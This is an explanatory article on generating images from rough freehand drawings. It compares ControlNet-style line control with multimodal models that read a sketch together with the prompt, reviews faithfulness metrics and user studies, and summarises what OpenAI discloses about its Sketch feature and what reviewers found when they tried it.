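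Bourouis and colleagues found that training ControlNet on real amateur drawings, with nothing else changed, made it worse. Its FID rose from 136 to 140 and its content score fell from 1.14 to 1.04. The lines in a freehand drawing don't coincide with the edges in the matching photograph, so the model gets contradictory examples of what a line means. Such drawings are also scarce. *d-Sketch* (2025) names the lack of paired sketches and images as one reason large diffusion models had had limited success with freehand input. The collection that Bourouis and colleagues used has 10,000 pairs, compared with ControlNet's 500,000 artificial scribbles. Methods designed for amateur drawings therefore don't require lines and edges to coincide.

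Lowering the control strength is an easier workaround, but it makes the image follow all the drawn lines less closely. The window frame may straighten, but the bed may also drift away from the wall.

### Control for newer diffusion models

Since 2023, most of the leading open diffusion models have used transformers instead of U-Nets. *NanoControl* (2025) lists Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α as diffusion transformers. A diffusion transformer splits the compressed image into image tokens and passes them through a stack of similar layers. In Flux, the prompt's tokens go through the same layers, so words and image areas can influence each other directly.

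This broke the older add-ons, since a diffusion transformer has no skip connections for ControlNet to add its output to. *Universal Few-Shot Spatial Control for Diffusion Models* (2025) instead adds the control signals inside the stack of layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5. It divides the model's 24 layers into 12 pairs and computes a set of control signals for each pair. With only 30 training examples, the method could make the model follow unfamiliar types of control picture, and it gave finer control than it did on a U-Net. However, the evidence for the transformer version consists of sample pictures, which are weaker support than a user study.

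*Simplifying Control Mechanism in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* cuts the parameters needed for control from 344.5 million to 2.7 million and reports results at least as good as ControlNet's. *EasyControl* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a plug-in for diffusion transformers. The plug-in learns each kind of control separately but can apply several together, such as a layout and a particular person's face.

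*ReaDiT Guidance* (September 2026) goes further in the same direction. It finds that the internal signals of a single transformer block are enough to predict and steer the spatial layout of the picture in progress. The method needs very little training data and also controls camera movement and motion in video. Needing little data could help with amateur drawings, because matching pictures for them are scarce. But the examples would have to be real drawings, because a model trained on clean edge maps will follow a wobbly line just as closely with thirty examples as with half a million.

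## Generators that read the drawing alongside the text

ControlNet and similar add-ons feed the drawing into the generator separately from the prompt. A multimodal model, which handles both text and pictures, instead turns the drawing into image tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the words. The picture it generates depends on the whole sequence, including earlier messages in the conversation.

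Suppose a user and a chatbot have been writing a story about a nervous greyhound. The user draws a rough dog and types only "make this a watercolour". A model that reads the conversation, drawing and request together can make the dog thin and anxious. ControlNet would get only the outline and those four words, so it would probably produce a dog of no particular breed.

### One sequence of words and image tokens

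For an autoregressive model, the probability of a particular finished picture is:

$$p(y \mid d, w, h) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, d, w, h)$$

- $y$ is the finished picture, written as a series of $N$ image tokens, $y_1$ to $y_N$.
- $d$ is the drawing, also as image tokens.
- $w$ is the prompt, as text tokens.
- $h$ is the earlier conversation, which may include both text and pictures.
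- The vertical bar means "given", so $p(y \mid d, w, h)$ is the probability of the picture given the drawing, the prompt and the conversation.
- The symbol $\prod$ means that the probabilities of all $N$ tokens are multiplied together. Each one takes into account the tokens already in place.

The model generates a picture one token at a time rather than comparing whole pictures. It calculates probabilities for the next token, usually picks one at random in proportion to them, then repeats this for the token after, so the same drawing and prompt can produce two different pictures. If the first token has a probability of 0.5, and the second has a probability of 0.4 given the first, the pair has a probability of 0.2.

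Nothing in the formula ties a spot in the result to the same spot in the drawing. If the dog's nose ends up where the user drew it, that is because the model learned from its training examples that pictures made from drawings usually keep the same arrangement. This is a strong tendency at best, and other parts of the sequence can outweigh it.

Emu3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is trained on such sequences. According to *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing* (2025), each training example starts with the caption, followed by the picture's resolution and then the image tokens, with a marker at the end of each row. The model therefore generates a picture from the top down. If it draws a dog's head before the paws, the paws have to fit the direction the head faces.

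### Two open models that read and generate pictures

*Emu3.5* (2025) describes the successor to Emu3, a model with 34.1 billion parameters from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The model's tokenizer turns pictures into tokens by replacing each patch of 16 by 16 pixels with one entry from a learned list of 131,072. The model's vocabulary contains these entries and 151,854 text tokens, and the model learned to predict the next token in the same way for both kinds.

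A drawing of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, and a finished picture of the same size takes another 4,096. The model can handle 32,768 tokens at once, which leaves about 24,600 for the prompt, the conversation and any other pictures.

This compresses a patch of that size from 6,144 bits in ordinary colour to 17, which is enough to pick one entry out of 131,072. The tokenizer can probably preserve the fact that a line crosses the patch, and roughly in which direction, but it may well lose a small wobble within the patch, which might matter to a skilled draughtsman more than to a beginner.

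BAAI trained Emu3.5 on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. The training data also included examples of making a new picture from existing ones. Generating thousands of tokens one at a time is slow, so BAAI then adapted the model to predict a picture's tokens in parallel, which made generating each image about 20 times faster. This approach therefore doesn't require generating tokens from top to bottom, as Emu3 did.

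BAAI found its own model, Emu3.5, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at making pictures from other pictures, and better at rendering text. Because BAAI ran the comparison itself and the result isn't specific to rough drawings, it mainly shows that a model with a fully published design can compete with a commercial one.

BAGEL, another open model, has a different design that combines diffusion and autoregression. Hybrids like this typically produce text token by token and pictures by removing noise. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) groups models that both read and generate pictures into three families: diffusion models, autoregressive models and hybrids. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active at a time, according to *ROVER* (2025). Its developers trained it on text and pictures mixed together.

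*ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on human evaluation, includes both BAGEL and GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model that the company has since shut down. These are the overall scores, where higher is better:

| What the model received | GPT-Image-1 | BAGEL |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Text and one reference image | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Text and several reference images | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Both models did worse with a reference image than with text alone, perhaps because having to match the image adds more ways to go wrong. Scores also varied a lot between pictures, especially for BAGEL. The reference images in this test are not necessarily drawings, so the scores are only a rough guide to how either model would handle a doodle.

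Developers of these models also differ on whether one tokenizer can serve for both recognising a drawing and reproducing it. Recognition depends mostly on the drawing's meaning (this is a dog), while reproduction depends on its appearance (the back curves like this). ILLUME+, another model that *ROVER* covers, uses two kinds of visual token. The model in *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) uses a single tokenizer for reading, generating and editing. *ARM* (2026) also presents a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model with one shared set of visual tokens. Its developers trained it last on preference feedback, so that people would like the pictures it generated and edited more.

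### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has been fairly open about the generator it released in March 2025 and much less so about its successors.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts GPT-4o image generation with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and describes the newer generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". The newer generator also accepts uploaded pictures, so it is one of the models that read a drawing together with the text.

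According to *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company's models before Images 2.0 "generate images by first producing specialized image tokens". A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took 272 tokens at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. In Emu3.5 the number of tokens depends only on the picture's size, so OpenAI's models must have worked differently, at least at the lower settings. The word "first" suggests that a later stage turns the tokens into pixels. Emu3.5 has an optional diffusion decoder for this, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI's models had one.

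OpenAI stopped describing the design with Images 2.0, in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the company called it a "generalist model" and "GPT for images" but declined to say whether it was diffusion, autoregressive or hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) explains that the thinking mode adds reasoning and tools such as web search, but this describes what happens around the generator rather than how it makes the picture.

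The architecture of Images 2.5, the model that arrived with Sketch, is no clearer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* names the two models, Flare and Sunburst, and lists "sketch-based generation" among the new features. It says in general terms that the training data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, but it doesn't give the architecture. For Images 2.6, OpenAI has disclosed that the model plans before it renders and that developers can adjust how much it plans, but a model from any of the three families could do that.

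OpenAI still charges for pictures by the token, but a token on a bill is a unit of price and doesn't show whether the newer models are autoregressive too. For Images 2.0, OpenAI notes that a larger picture sometimes uses fewer output tokens than a smaller one at the same quality, so the count can't simply be the number of equal-sized patches in the picture.

The left side of the formula is a reasonable description of Sketch, since the picture depends on the drawing, the prompt and, at least during later edits, the conversation. The token-by-token product on the right side is documented for OpenAI's 2025 generator, but not for any model that Sketch has used. Images 2.5 and 2.6 may well work that way, but they may also combine it with diffusion or include a line constraint that OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

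### A dog with five legs

The two approaches differ most when a drawing contains something unlikely. Suppose a user draws a dog with five strokes under its body. What follows is reasoning about the two designs, not a test result.

A generator with a line constraint at full strength turns the five strokes into five pairs of edges, which it most naturally fills in as five furry legs. The picture is the same whether the user drew the fifth leg by mistake or meant to draw a five-legged dog, because the lines are the same.

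A model that interprets the drawing has more options. It may treat the extra stroke as a mistake and leave it out. If the stroke is near the back and the dog has no tail, the model may turn the stroke into a tail. It may also make the stroke the leg of a second dog standing behind the first, or keep all five legs on one dog.

Leaving out the fifth leg is often the better guess. Suppose 1,000 people each draw a dog. Two want five legs and draw five. Ten others want four but add a stray stroke, or draw the tail so low that it looks like a leg. A model that always draws four legs is right for ten of these twelve drawings, while a model strictly constrained to follow the drawing is right for two.

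But the two people who wanted five legs get a four-legged dog, and they probably care most about the number of legs. Training on pictures in which nearly every dog has four legs pushes models toward the same result, although they don't explicitly do this calculation. Preference feedback could push them further if the raters don't see the drawings, because a fifth leg would then look like a typical AI error.

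Users can correct how the generator reads a drawing by adding words, which is the main advantage of putting the drawing and the conversation in one sequence. Writing "The dog has five legs on purpose" makes a five-legged picture much more likely, and an earlier message about an alien pet might too. If the generator is instead constrained to follow the drawn lines, a user who drew the fifth leg by accident has to erase it or lower the control strength for the whole drawing.

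Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's 2025 generator, GPT-4o, followed a sketch's lines loosely. In *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025), the diffusion model FLUX with ControlNet kept closer to a sketch's geometry than GPT-4o did, and in *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025), GPT-4o drew a shrimp facing the opposite way to the sketch. The evidence for the newer models is less direct. OpenAI warns that they may have difficulty placing elements precisely when the layout matters. It also says that a mask, a file marking which part of a picture to edit, is only guidance, and that the model may not follow its exact shape. If a drawing works like a mask, the model may not keep a fifth leg that the user drew.

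According to OpenAI's developer guide, Images 2.0 processes every input image at high fidelity, which should make it more likely to keep whatever the user drew, including mistakes. The only way to find out whether Images 2.5 and 2.6 do the same is to draw the dog several times.

### Sending a drawing through the API

Developers who build their own canvas can send the drawing to the same family of models. OpenAI's API has one address for making pictures from text alone and another, called edits, for requests that include pictures. Despite its name, edits can also make new pictures based on references. In OpenAI's example, a developer sends four product photos and asks for a gift basket containing all the products. Developers can send a drawing the same way, as an input image with a prompt.

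On the day Images 2.5 came out, developer Simon Willison added support for reference images to his command-line tool. He sent Sunburst a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it. He got back a chart with a cartoon raccoon in front of it.

The main choices for a drawing are these:

- **Model.** Flare and Sunburst exist in both 2.5 and 2.6. In OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, the company advises developers who are happy with Sunburst's results to try Flare on the same task and switch only if the quality holds up and the wait gets shorter.
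- **Size.** Images 2.5 accepts custom dimensions, as long as both sides are multiples of 16 and neither is more than three times the other. Developers can therefore match the proportions of their canvas.
- **Quality.** There are five levels, from low to max. Low is for quick drafts, which makes it a sensible way to check whether the model has understood the drawing.
- **Complexity.** This setting is new in 2.6 and controls how much the model plans before rendering. The levels are low, medium and high, and high is the default.

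According to OpenAI, high complexity can help with relationships between objects, which are much of what a drawing conveys, but it can also add unwanted changes. It seems worth trying both high and low complexity, since a crowded room plan may need the planning, while a single outline could come out closer to the original with less.

The API also has a field called markup, for drawing on an existing picture. It takes a transparent layer with the same width and height as the picture underneath, so a rough drawing on its own belongs in the ordinary image field. 2.6 can also produce SVG files, which designers can edit shape by shape, but only from text requests, so a developer can't turn a sketched logo into an SVG in one step.

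Earlier models had an input fidelity setting that controlled how strongly the model preserved details from input images, loosely similar to ControlNet's strength setting. OpenAI lists it only for those models, and developers can't change it in Images 2.0. A developer on the forum, in *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, suggested that choosing Sunburst now has much the same effect, but that is one user's impression.

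Apps that need a conversation can use OpenAI's Responses API instead, where a general model such as GPT-6 Astra handles the chat and calls the image model as a tool. The general model also rewrites the user's prompt automatically, and developers can read the new version, which could help explain a lost leg. If the rewritten prompt mentions a dog with a long tail, the general model misread the drawing before the image model started. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether ChatGPT handles drawings from Sketch this way.

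#### What one picture costs

The price depends on three token counts:

$$\text{cost in dollars} = \frac{5T + 8D + 30Y}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here $T$ is the number of text tokens in the prompt, $D$ is the number of image tokens for the drawing, and $Y$ is the number for the finished picture. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, lists these rates, and Sunburst's are the same. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), lists the same rates for 2.6.

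OpenAI's calculator estimates 823 output tokens for one picture from Images 2.6. The token count for the drawing is less certain because the forum user found that OpenAI hadn't documented it for Images 2.5. The table assumes 1,000 tokens for the drawing and 100 for the prompt.

| Part | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100 (assumed) | $5 | $0.0005 |
| Drawing | 1,000 (assumed) | $8 | $0.0080 |
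| Finished picture | 823 | $30 | $0.0247 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.0332** |

That is about 3.3 cents a picture. If the drawing took 4,000 tokens instead, the total would be 5.7 cents, and the drawing would cost more than the finished picture. At the highest quality settings, the finished picture accounts for most of the cost. The Next Web put typical costs for Images 2.0, which has the same token rates, at 4 to 35 cents per image. The API reports how many tokens each request used, so developers can check these estimates against their own usage.

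Flare isn't necessarily cheaper than Sunburst, since the two can use different numbers of tokens for the same picture. OpenAI recommends measuring the cost per accepted image, which is probably the most important figure for drawings. If the model misreads every second drawing, a cost of 3.3 cents per image becomes 6.6 cents per accepted image.

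## How closely an image should follow a rough drawing

A rough drawing mixes features the user intended with accidents of imprecise drawing. Suppose someone draws a stick figure flying a kite, with a small dog on the left and a house on the right. They want one person, one dog, one kite and one house, with the person in the middle and one arm raised. They didn't mean the house to lean, or the person's head to be wider than the shoulders. The generator gets only the lines, so it has to infer which features are deliberate.

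Size is especially hard to interpret. If the house is shorter than the person, the user may have meant it to be far away, or may have drawn the person first and run out of room. In the first case, the image should show a distant house, and in the second, a full-sized house right behind the person.

### Four things "following the drawing" can mean

When users complain that an image didn't follow their drawing, they may mean any of these:

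| Sense | What the image should keep | A failure in the kite picture |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | What the drawing shows, and how many of each | A second dog appears |
| Layout | Positions, relative sizes and poses | The house is on the left |
| Outline | The path of the drawn lines | The roof is flatter than the user drew it |
| Style | The look of the drawing itself, such as thick lines or flat colour | The crayon look disappears |

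Few users want all four. Someone who asks for a photograph is deliberately giving up the drawing's style. A fashion designer may care most about the outline of a sleeve, while someone planning a room may care mostly about layout.

Sometimes a generator can't keep all four. A stick figure's arms and legs are single lines with no thickness, and no photograph of a person has that outline. A generator that keeps the outline has to make something other than a person, such as a wire sculpture, so the object is wrong. If it makes a realistic person, it can use the lines only for the pose. A realistic body also takes up more room than a few lines. If the user drew the dog right against the figure's leg, the generator has to move the dog, make the person thinner or hide part of the dog, so the layout changes a little.

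Researchers who work on amateur drawings have mostly chosen to keep the objects and layout and to be flexible about the outline.

### Early methods for amateurs

*It's All About Your Sketch* (Koley, Bhunia and colleagues, 2024) attributes deformed results to the way ControlNet and T2I-Adapter turn drawn lines directly into edges. Its method converts the drawing into a list of 77 vectors, the form an encoded prompt normally takes. The generator then gets something like a very detailed description instead of a map of edges, and the user doesn't have to type anything.

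Researchers asked 25 people who weren't artists to make 40 drawings each and rate the generated photos from 1 to 5 based on both realism and fidelity. They also calculated an automatic fidelity score.

| Method | What the generator received | People's rating | Automatic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koley and colleagues' method | The drawing, converted | 4.52 | 0.81 |
| ControlNet | The lines and the object's name | 3.68 | 0.62 |
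| Name only | The object's name | 3.13 | 0.36 |
| T2I-Adapter | The lines and the object's name | 3.11 | 0.56 |

The name-only method used the drawing just to identify the object, then asked an ordinary generator for "a photo of" that object. People rated its pictures about as highly as T2I-Adapter's, even though its generator never received the lines. They may have preferred a clean photo that didn't match the drawing to a deformed one that did, but we can't confirm that because a single rating covered both realism and fidelity.

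The automatic score has a different weakness. Koley and colleagues trained their generator using the same model that computes the score, one that matches sketches to photos. When they trained the generator without that model, their score fell from 0.81 to 0.45, below ControlNet's. People's ratings are therefore better evidence that the method works.

Each training drawing showed a single object from one of 125 categories, so this work provides little evidence about layout or counting objects. Without a prompt, the method also confused apples with pears and zebras with horses.

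*KnobGen* (Navard, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the line-following add-ons but limits their influence. It sends the drawing along two paths. The first extracts the drawing's general content and combines it with the prompt. The second is an ordinary ControlNet or T2I-Adapter that supplies the exact lines. A setting called the knob determines when the second path switches off.

In a study of KnobGen, 100 people each rated ten images from 0 to 10 on how well they matched the drawing, how well they matched the prompt, and how good they looked. The methods matched the prompt about equally well, but KnobGen scored higher than ControlNet and T2I-Adapter on matching the drawing and on looks. The automatic results are less informative about amateurs, because a program had made 500 of the 600 test drawings by tracing photos.

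### Tests on freehand drawings since 2025

A generator's training examples determine which flaws in a drawing it learns to correct. For *DreamOmni3*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025) made 8,000 examples by having OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 redraw objects from existing pictures as simple doodles, then placing each doodle on a white canvas in the object's original position. They chose this method over an edge detector because people's drawings are imperfect and the model has to learn to improve them. Each doodle matches the object's position but only roughly matches its outline, so the model should learn to keep a drawing's layout and follow its lines loosely. But an image model's doodles probably lack some typical human mistakes, such as running out of room for a house.

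Bourouis and colleagues measured the effect of control strength on freehand scenes and also trained a generator on such scenes. An encoder first identifies which part of a drawing shows each object, such as a bear. The training then rewards the generator for applying the word "bear" in that area, and doesn't compare the result with a photo pixel by pixel. When making a picture, the method intervenes only in the first 10% of the denoising steps.

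In the user study, 23 participants each compared 20 pairs of images, with one image in each pair from the new method. When the other image came from ControlNet on the same version of Stable Diffusion, participants judged the new method's image more photorealistic 70% of the time, more similar to the sketch 65% of the time, and the better trade-off between the two 89% of the time. The last figure is probably so high because ControlNet's image was often good on one of these measures and bad on the other.

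Bourouis and colleagues also showed that testing on tracings is misleading. Among the five methods they compared, T2I-Adapter ranked first on all three automatic measures when tested on clean synthetic sketches, but fourth on all three when tested on freehand drawings.

People usually want to see a result before they finish drawing, so *ProgressNet* (Basu, Utintu and Song, 2026) replayed 10,000 freehand scenes stroke by stroke and generated images at several stages. With ControlNet on the open model FLUX, the images became less realistic as people drew more. Their FID (distance from real photos) rose from 33 with 10% of the drawing on the canvas to 68 with the complete drawing. This is probably because the prompt mostly determines the image at first, and each new stroke then gives ControlNet another crooked line to follow. On drawings of single objects, FID rose much less, from 105 to 116.

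Their own system also gives the generator the previous image, and its FID stayed at about 37 throughout. When the user erases something, the system first paints that part of the previous image white so the old object doesn't come back. Each new image takes about 0.8 seconds. In a blind comparison of six methods, viewers chose its erasing results 85% of the time, although this was based on only 12 examples.

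Basu and colleagues cite OpenAI's tool as the latest step in controlling images by drawing, but they measured only open models. They tried Google's Nano Banana Pro through its public chat interface, explicitly asking it to follow the sketch, and included some examples in the paper. They left it out of the numerical comparison because the closed system didn't allow a controlled test. ChatGPT poses much the same problem, so these numbers show how difficult freehand drawings are, but not how well Sketch handles them.

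*SketchDynamics* (2026) comes closer to how a multimodal model might read a drawing. Participants tried 24 times to turn free-form sketches into animations, and the model often put a sketch's meaning ahead of its exact geometry. It handled some very abstract marks. Its failures included a path through a maze and a bouncing ball, perhaps because both depend on the exact line.

### What the scores measure

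The most literal way to measure faithfulness is to detect the edges in the finished image and check how many lie on the drawn lines. This measures only outlines, so in the kite picture a leaning house would score better than a straight one, and an image with the user's strokes printed across it would score very well. Examples from Basu and colleagues show that FLUX with ControlNet does leave visible stroke marks in its images.

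CLIP-type scores compare content instead. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists, $a$ and $b$:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here $a$ stands for the finished image, but $b$ varies between studies. Navard and colleagues use the prompt, so an image can score high without following the drawing at all. Bourouis and colleagues use the drawing, which is more useful here. However, their generator builds on the same kind of sketch encoder as the score, so it may have an advantage similar to the one in Koley's study. CLIP is also better at general content than at fine detail, and may well give an image of three birds nearly the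 same score as an image of four.

FID doesn't use the drawing. LPIPS, another common measure, compares the generated image with a reference photo, which in the freehand tests is the photo people saw before drawing from memory. If someone drew a dog on the wrong side, LPIPS penalises the generator for putting it there.

Two of these scores can be checked against people's choices using Bourouis and colleagues' results. The last two columns of this table show how often people preferred each method's image to one from the researchers' own generator.

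| Method | FID (lower is better) | Similarity to the drawing (higher is better) | Chosen as more photorealistic | Chosen as more like the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlNet, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 136 | 1.14 | 21% | 31% |
| T2I-Adapter, drawing active for 20% of steps | 144 | −0.20 | 35% | 37% |
| T2I-Adapter, drawing active for 40% of steps | 160 | 0.21 | 39% | 36% |
| ControlNet, SDXL | 174 | 0.03 | 45% | 37% |

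FID ranks the four methods in the reverse order of people's judgments of realism. The similarity score puts the first ControlNet far ahead, but people chose its images least often as resembling the sketch. (The score can exceed 1, unlike a plain cosine, so it must be scaled in some way.) The study was small, with 460 comparisons across the four methods, and the gaps of one or two points in the last column mean little. Still, the disagreement is large enough to make automatic scores alone weak evidence about freehand drawings.

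Measuring a whole drawing session is even harder. One could check how similar each image is to the previous one, but a generator that ignored every new stroke would then get a perfect score. Basu and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing the similarity by the FID:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100 \times \text{similarity between successive images}}{\text{FID}}$$

For FLUX with ControlNet, this score fell from 1.84 early in the drawing to 1.00 at the end. Multiplying the score by the FID gives the similarity, which rose from 0.60 to 0.68, so the whole decline came from worse image quality. The formula also doesn't really solve the original problem, because neither part of it involves the drawing, and a generator that kept returning the same realistic photo would still score well.

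Human judgments are better, provided that people judge realism and consistency with the sketch separately. *Component-Aware Sketch-to-Image Generation Using Self-Attention Encoding and Coordinate-Preserving Fusion* (2026) describes a study in which 45 people chose the most photorealistic image and the one most consistent with the sketch. The paper's "mean opinion score" is the share of comparisons that a method won, which was between 0.66 and 0.74 for the new method. Koley and colleagues used the same term for a mark out of five, so readers can't compare the two papers' scores.

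Who judges the images also matters. Koley's participants made drawings themselves, and only the person who drew a leaning house knows whether it should lean. Other people can judge whether the image matches the lines, but they have to infer what the person meant to draw, as the generator does.

Some benchmarks now use an AI model as the judge. *VectorGym* (2026), which tests whether models can turn sketches into SVG files, uses one to score the results from 0 to 5. The judge is instructed to treat counts, colours and relative positions as important and to ignore slight geometric deviations, which covers objects and layout well. It is also instructed to penalise added elements more heavily than small omissions. That makes sense for a logo, but someone who draws a kite in Sketch usually wants the generator to add the sky.

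### Choosing the balance with a number or with words

Control strength is the usual numerical setting for how closely an image follows a drawing, and its best value depends on the drawing. Koley and colleagues tried a range of strengths in T2I-Adapter on sketches of a cat, a dolphin, a rabbit and a teapot, and had to pick the best balance by hand each time. High values suited the more accurate sketches but deformed the images made from abstract ones.

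The knob from Navard and colleagues changes the timing instead:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{coarse}}(t) + f_{\text{fine}}(t) & \text{if } t \le \gamma \\ f_{\text{coarse}}(t) & \text{if } t > \gamma \end{cases}$$

Here $t$ is the current denoising step, $f_{\text{coarse}}$ is the general content of the drawing and prompt, and $f_{\text{fine}}$ is the exact lines. The user sets $\gamma$ (gamma), the last step at which the lines affect the image. With 50 steps, a value of 20 gives a loose interpretation and 50 gives the closest match. The general content stays active throughout. This matters because when Navard and colleagues added the $\gamma$ setting to T2I-Adapter without $f_{\text{coarse}}$, low values made the image lose spatial coherence.

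A user can easily adjust a number in small steps and try several values on the same drawing. But each of these settings applies to the whole drawing, so a value that straightens the house may also lose the raised arm. The user also can't use a number to tell the generator that the round thing is an apple and not a pear.

Koley and colleagues have a program estimate how abstract a drawing is, so the user doesn't have to set how closely the image should follow it. This helps beginners, but the program may treat a skilled illustrator who draws a crooked house on purpose the same as someone who can't draw a straight one.

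Sketch users have to use words. For the kite picture, they could write:

"Make this a realistic photo. Keep one person, one dog, one kite and one house, in the same positions and with the person's arm raised. Give the person natural proportions and make the walls of the house straight. The house is small because it is far away."

In this prompt, the user describes the objects, layout, outline and style separately and explains the size of the house, which no single number could do. Words work much less well for describing a particular curve, though, or for asking for a house that leans slightly less than the drawn one. The model also may not do what the user asks.

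Bourouis and colleagues tested this approach by asking FLUX.1 Kontext, a general image editor, to convert each sketch into a photorealistic image of the scene in the caption. It scored slightly better than ControlNet with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on FID (132 against 136) and on similarity to the drawing (1.23 against 1.14). It scored worse than their specialised method (122 and 1.29), and in one example it failed to place a dog properly in the grass. Because these scores agree poorly with people's judgments, the safest conclusion is that a plain request in words can compete with an older line-following add-on.

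Colour labels like those in the bedroom plan, which Xia and colleagues also favour, could make written instructions more precise. In Sketch, someone could draw the roof in red and everything else in black, then write "Follow the red lines exactly and treat the black ones as a rough guide. The colours are only labels." If the model follows this instruction, the user can choose how closely it keeps to each line, but it may instead make the roof red.

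## What reviewers found when they tried Sketch

Most of the public evidence about Sketch comes from journalists, although researchers have measured how open models handle freehand drawings. TechRadar, The Verge and the Chinese outlet APPSO tried Sketch with their own drawings, at most five in total. Several other reviewers wrote about Sketch but focused on photographs and the editing tools.

### A sign, a cat and a film poster

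TechRadar's Graham Barlow published his test on 8 September, the day of the launch, after 24 hours with Images 2.5. He drew a sign. The canvas reminded him of MS Paint in 1995, but he found it good enough for a quick sketch with a finger or a mouse. He shows his drawing and the finished image but doesn't discuss how closely they match, and he gives neither the full prompt nor the number of attempts.

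Barlow thinks Sketch is useful when drawing an idea is quicker than describing it. He put it second among the three new features he expected people to use, behind the editing tools, which he called "a real game-changer" for his own work with images. His verdict on the update as a whole was "welcome, if not groundbreaking", and he could see why OpenAI hadn't called it Images 3.0. He also found ChatGPT's image section so overcrowded that the best new features were a little hard to find.

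A sign is a fairly easy subject. It's usually one flat object facing the viewer, so the model doesn't have to work out perspective or which objects are behind others. But handwritten words on a sign test whether the model can read them and spell them correctly.

The Verge also tested Sketch on launch day, turning the mouse-drawn cat into a realistic photo, according to gen-ai.news. AInauten, a German AI news digest, repeats what appear to be the opening lines of The Verge's article, in which the reporter describes making the cat picture with Sketch. The picture therefore probably came from a real test and wasn't one of OpenAI's sample images.

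The Verge's drawing was probably clumsy enough to count as a beginner's, since it's hard to draw smooth curves with a mouse. But ChatGPT can make a realistic photo of a cat from the word "cat" alone, like the name-only method in Koley and colleagues' study. To know whether the drawing made a difference, we'd have to check whether the cat in the photo matches the drawn one in pose, direction and tail position. The account on gen-ai.news covers only recognition and realism.

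AInauten itself says that Sketch's limits are in precision. It expects that users will have to clean up exact brand specifications and any text that must be legible. This may well be right, but AInauten gives no example.

APPSO, which belongs to the Chinese technology site ifanr, chose harder subjects. It drew a still life and a film poster with two leaning buildings and a hanging figure, and it gave ChatGPT a scribbled notice about a puppy. The results kept the composition. APPSO's prompt left the model some latitude, so details that differ from the drawing aren't necessarily mistakes.

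The poster is the most informative of the five drawings. Most film posters don't have two buildings and a hanging figure, so unless the prompt described the scene in detail, the model must have taken the arrangement from the drawing. The buildings' crooked lines could be deliberate or accidental. Leaning buildings look dramatic on a film poster, so it makes sense to keep them. Asking for an estate agent's brochure from the same drawing would be a harder test. Composition is a loose standard here too, since two upright buildings in the same places would also preserve it.

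### Reviews that mostly tested photos and editing

Axios had access to Images 2.5 before the launch and gave it three main tasks, but reports no picture that started as a drawing in Sketch. For the first, the reviewers uploaded a photo of a cat and asked for suggestions. ChatGPT's ideas included a film noir detective, a stained-glass window and a Renaissance portrait. One result was a mock anatomical diagram that labelled the cat's brain a "treat detection organ".

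The second task was a tattoo. A friend of the reviewer supplied a photo of her arm tattoo and a written description of what she wanted around it, and ChatGPT returned four designs. She asked for some parts to be lighter and circled a spot she wanted changed on one design. After seeing the revisions, she asked for something in between, and got it. This is the closest Axios came to testing a drawing as input, but the circle only showed where to make a change, not what the new part should look like.

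The third was a logo for Axios' coverage of the 2028 Olympics, without the word "Olympics" or the rings. The first version was "a bit underwhelming", and the reviewers got a better one by suggesting, in words, a sun behind a downtown silhouette. Sketch would have suited this task because a circle behind a row of rectangles takes a few seconds to draw and shows how high the sun should be. Axios praised the tools that let users place text and sketch an object to add to an existing image. It also interviewed OpenAI's Adele Li about the purpose of Sketch.

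Other outlets also preferred to test with photos. The day after the launch, according to gen-ai.news, the photography site PetaPixel turned a real person into a medieval knight to see how well the model preserved his likeness. When Images 2.6 came out, TechRadar's reviewer turned his cat into an animated GIF. Better likeness was one of OpenAI's main claims for Images 2.5. It's also easier to judge than the result of a rough drawing, because reviewers know what their own face or cat looks like, while a drawing has no correct result to compare against.

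Some of the enthusiastic coverage doesn't describe a test. Malwina Kuśmierek's *ChatGPT dostał świetną nową funkcję. Twoje bazgroły zamieni w coś sensownego* (Spider's Web, 2026) tells Polish readers that a circle, a few strokes and a crooked cat may be enough for a new picture, and that it doesn't matter whether they can draw. The article includes three Sketch images, identified by their file names as a rose, stars and a tit (the bird). It doesn't explain who drew them or what the prompts were, so they may be OpenAI's own examples. SiliconANGLE's view that Sketch will mostly benefit people with a stylus is also a prediction. It's plausible, but neither Barlow nor The Verge's reporter seems to have tried a stylus.

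### A prompt for "my terrible drawing"

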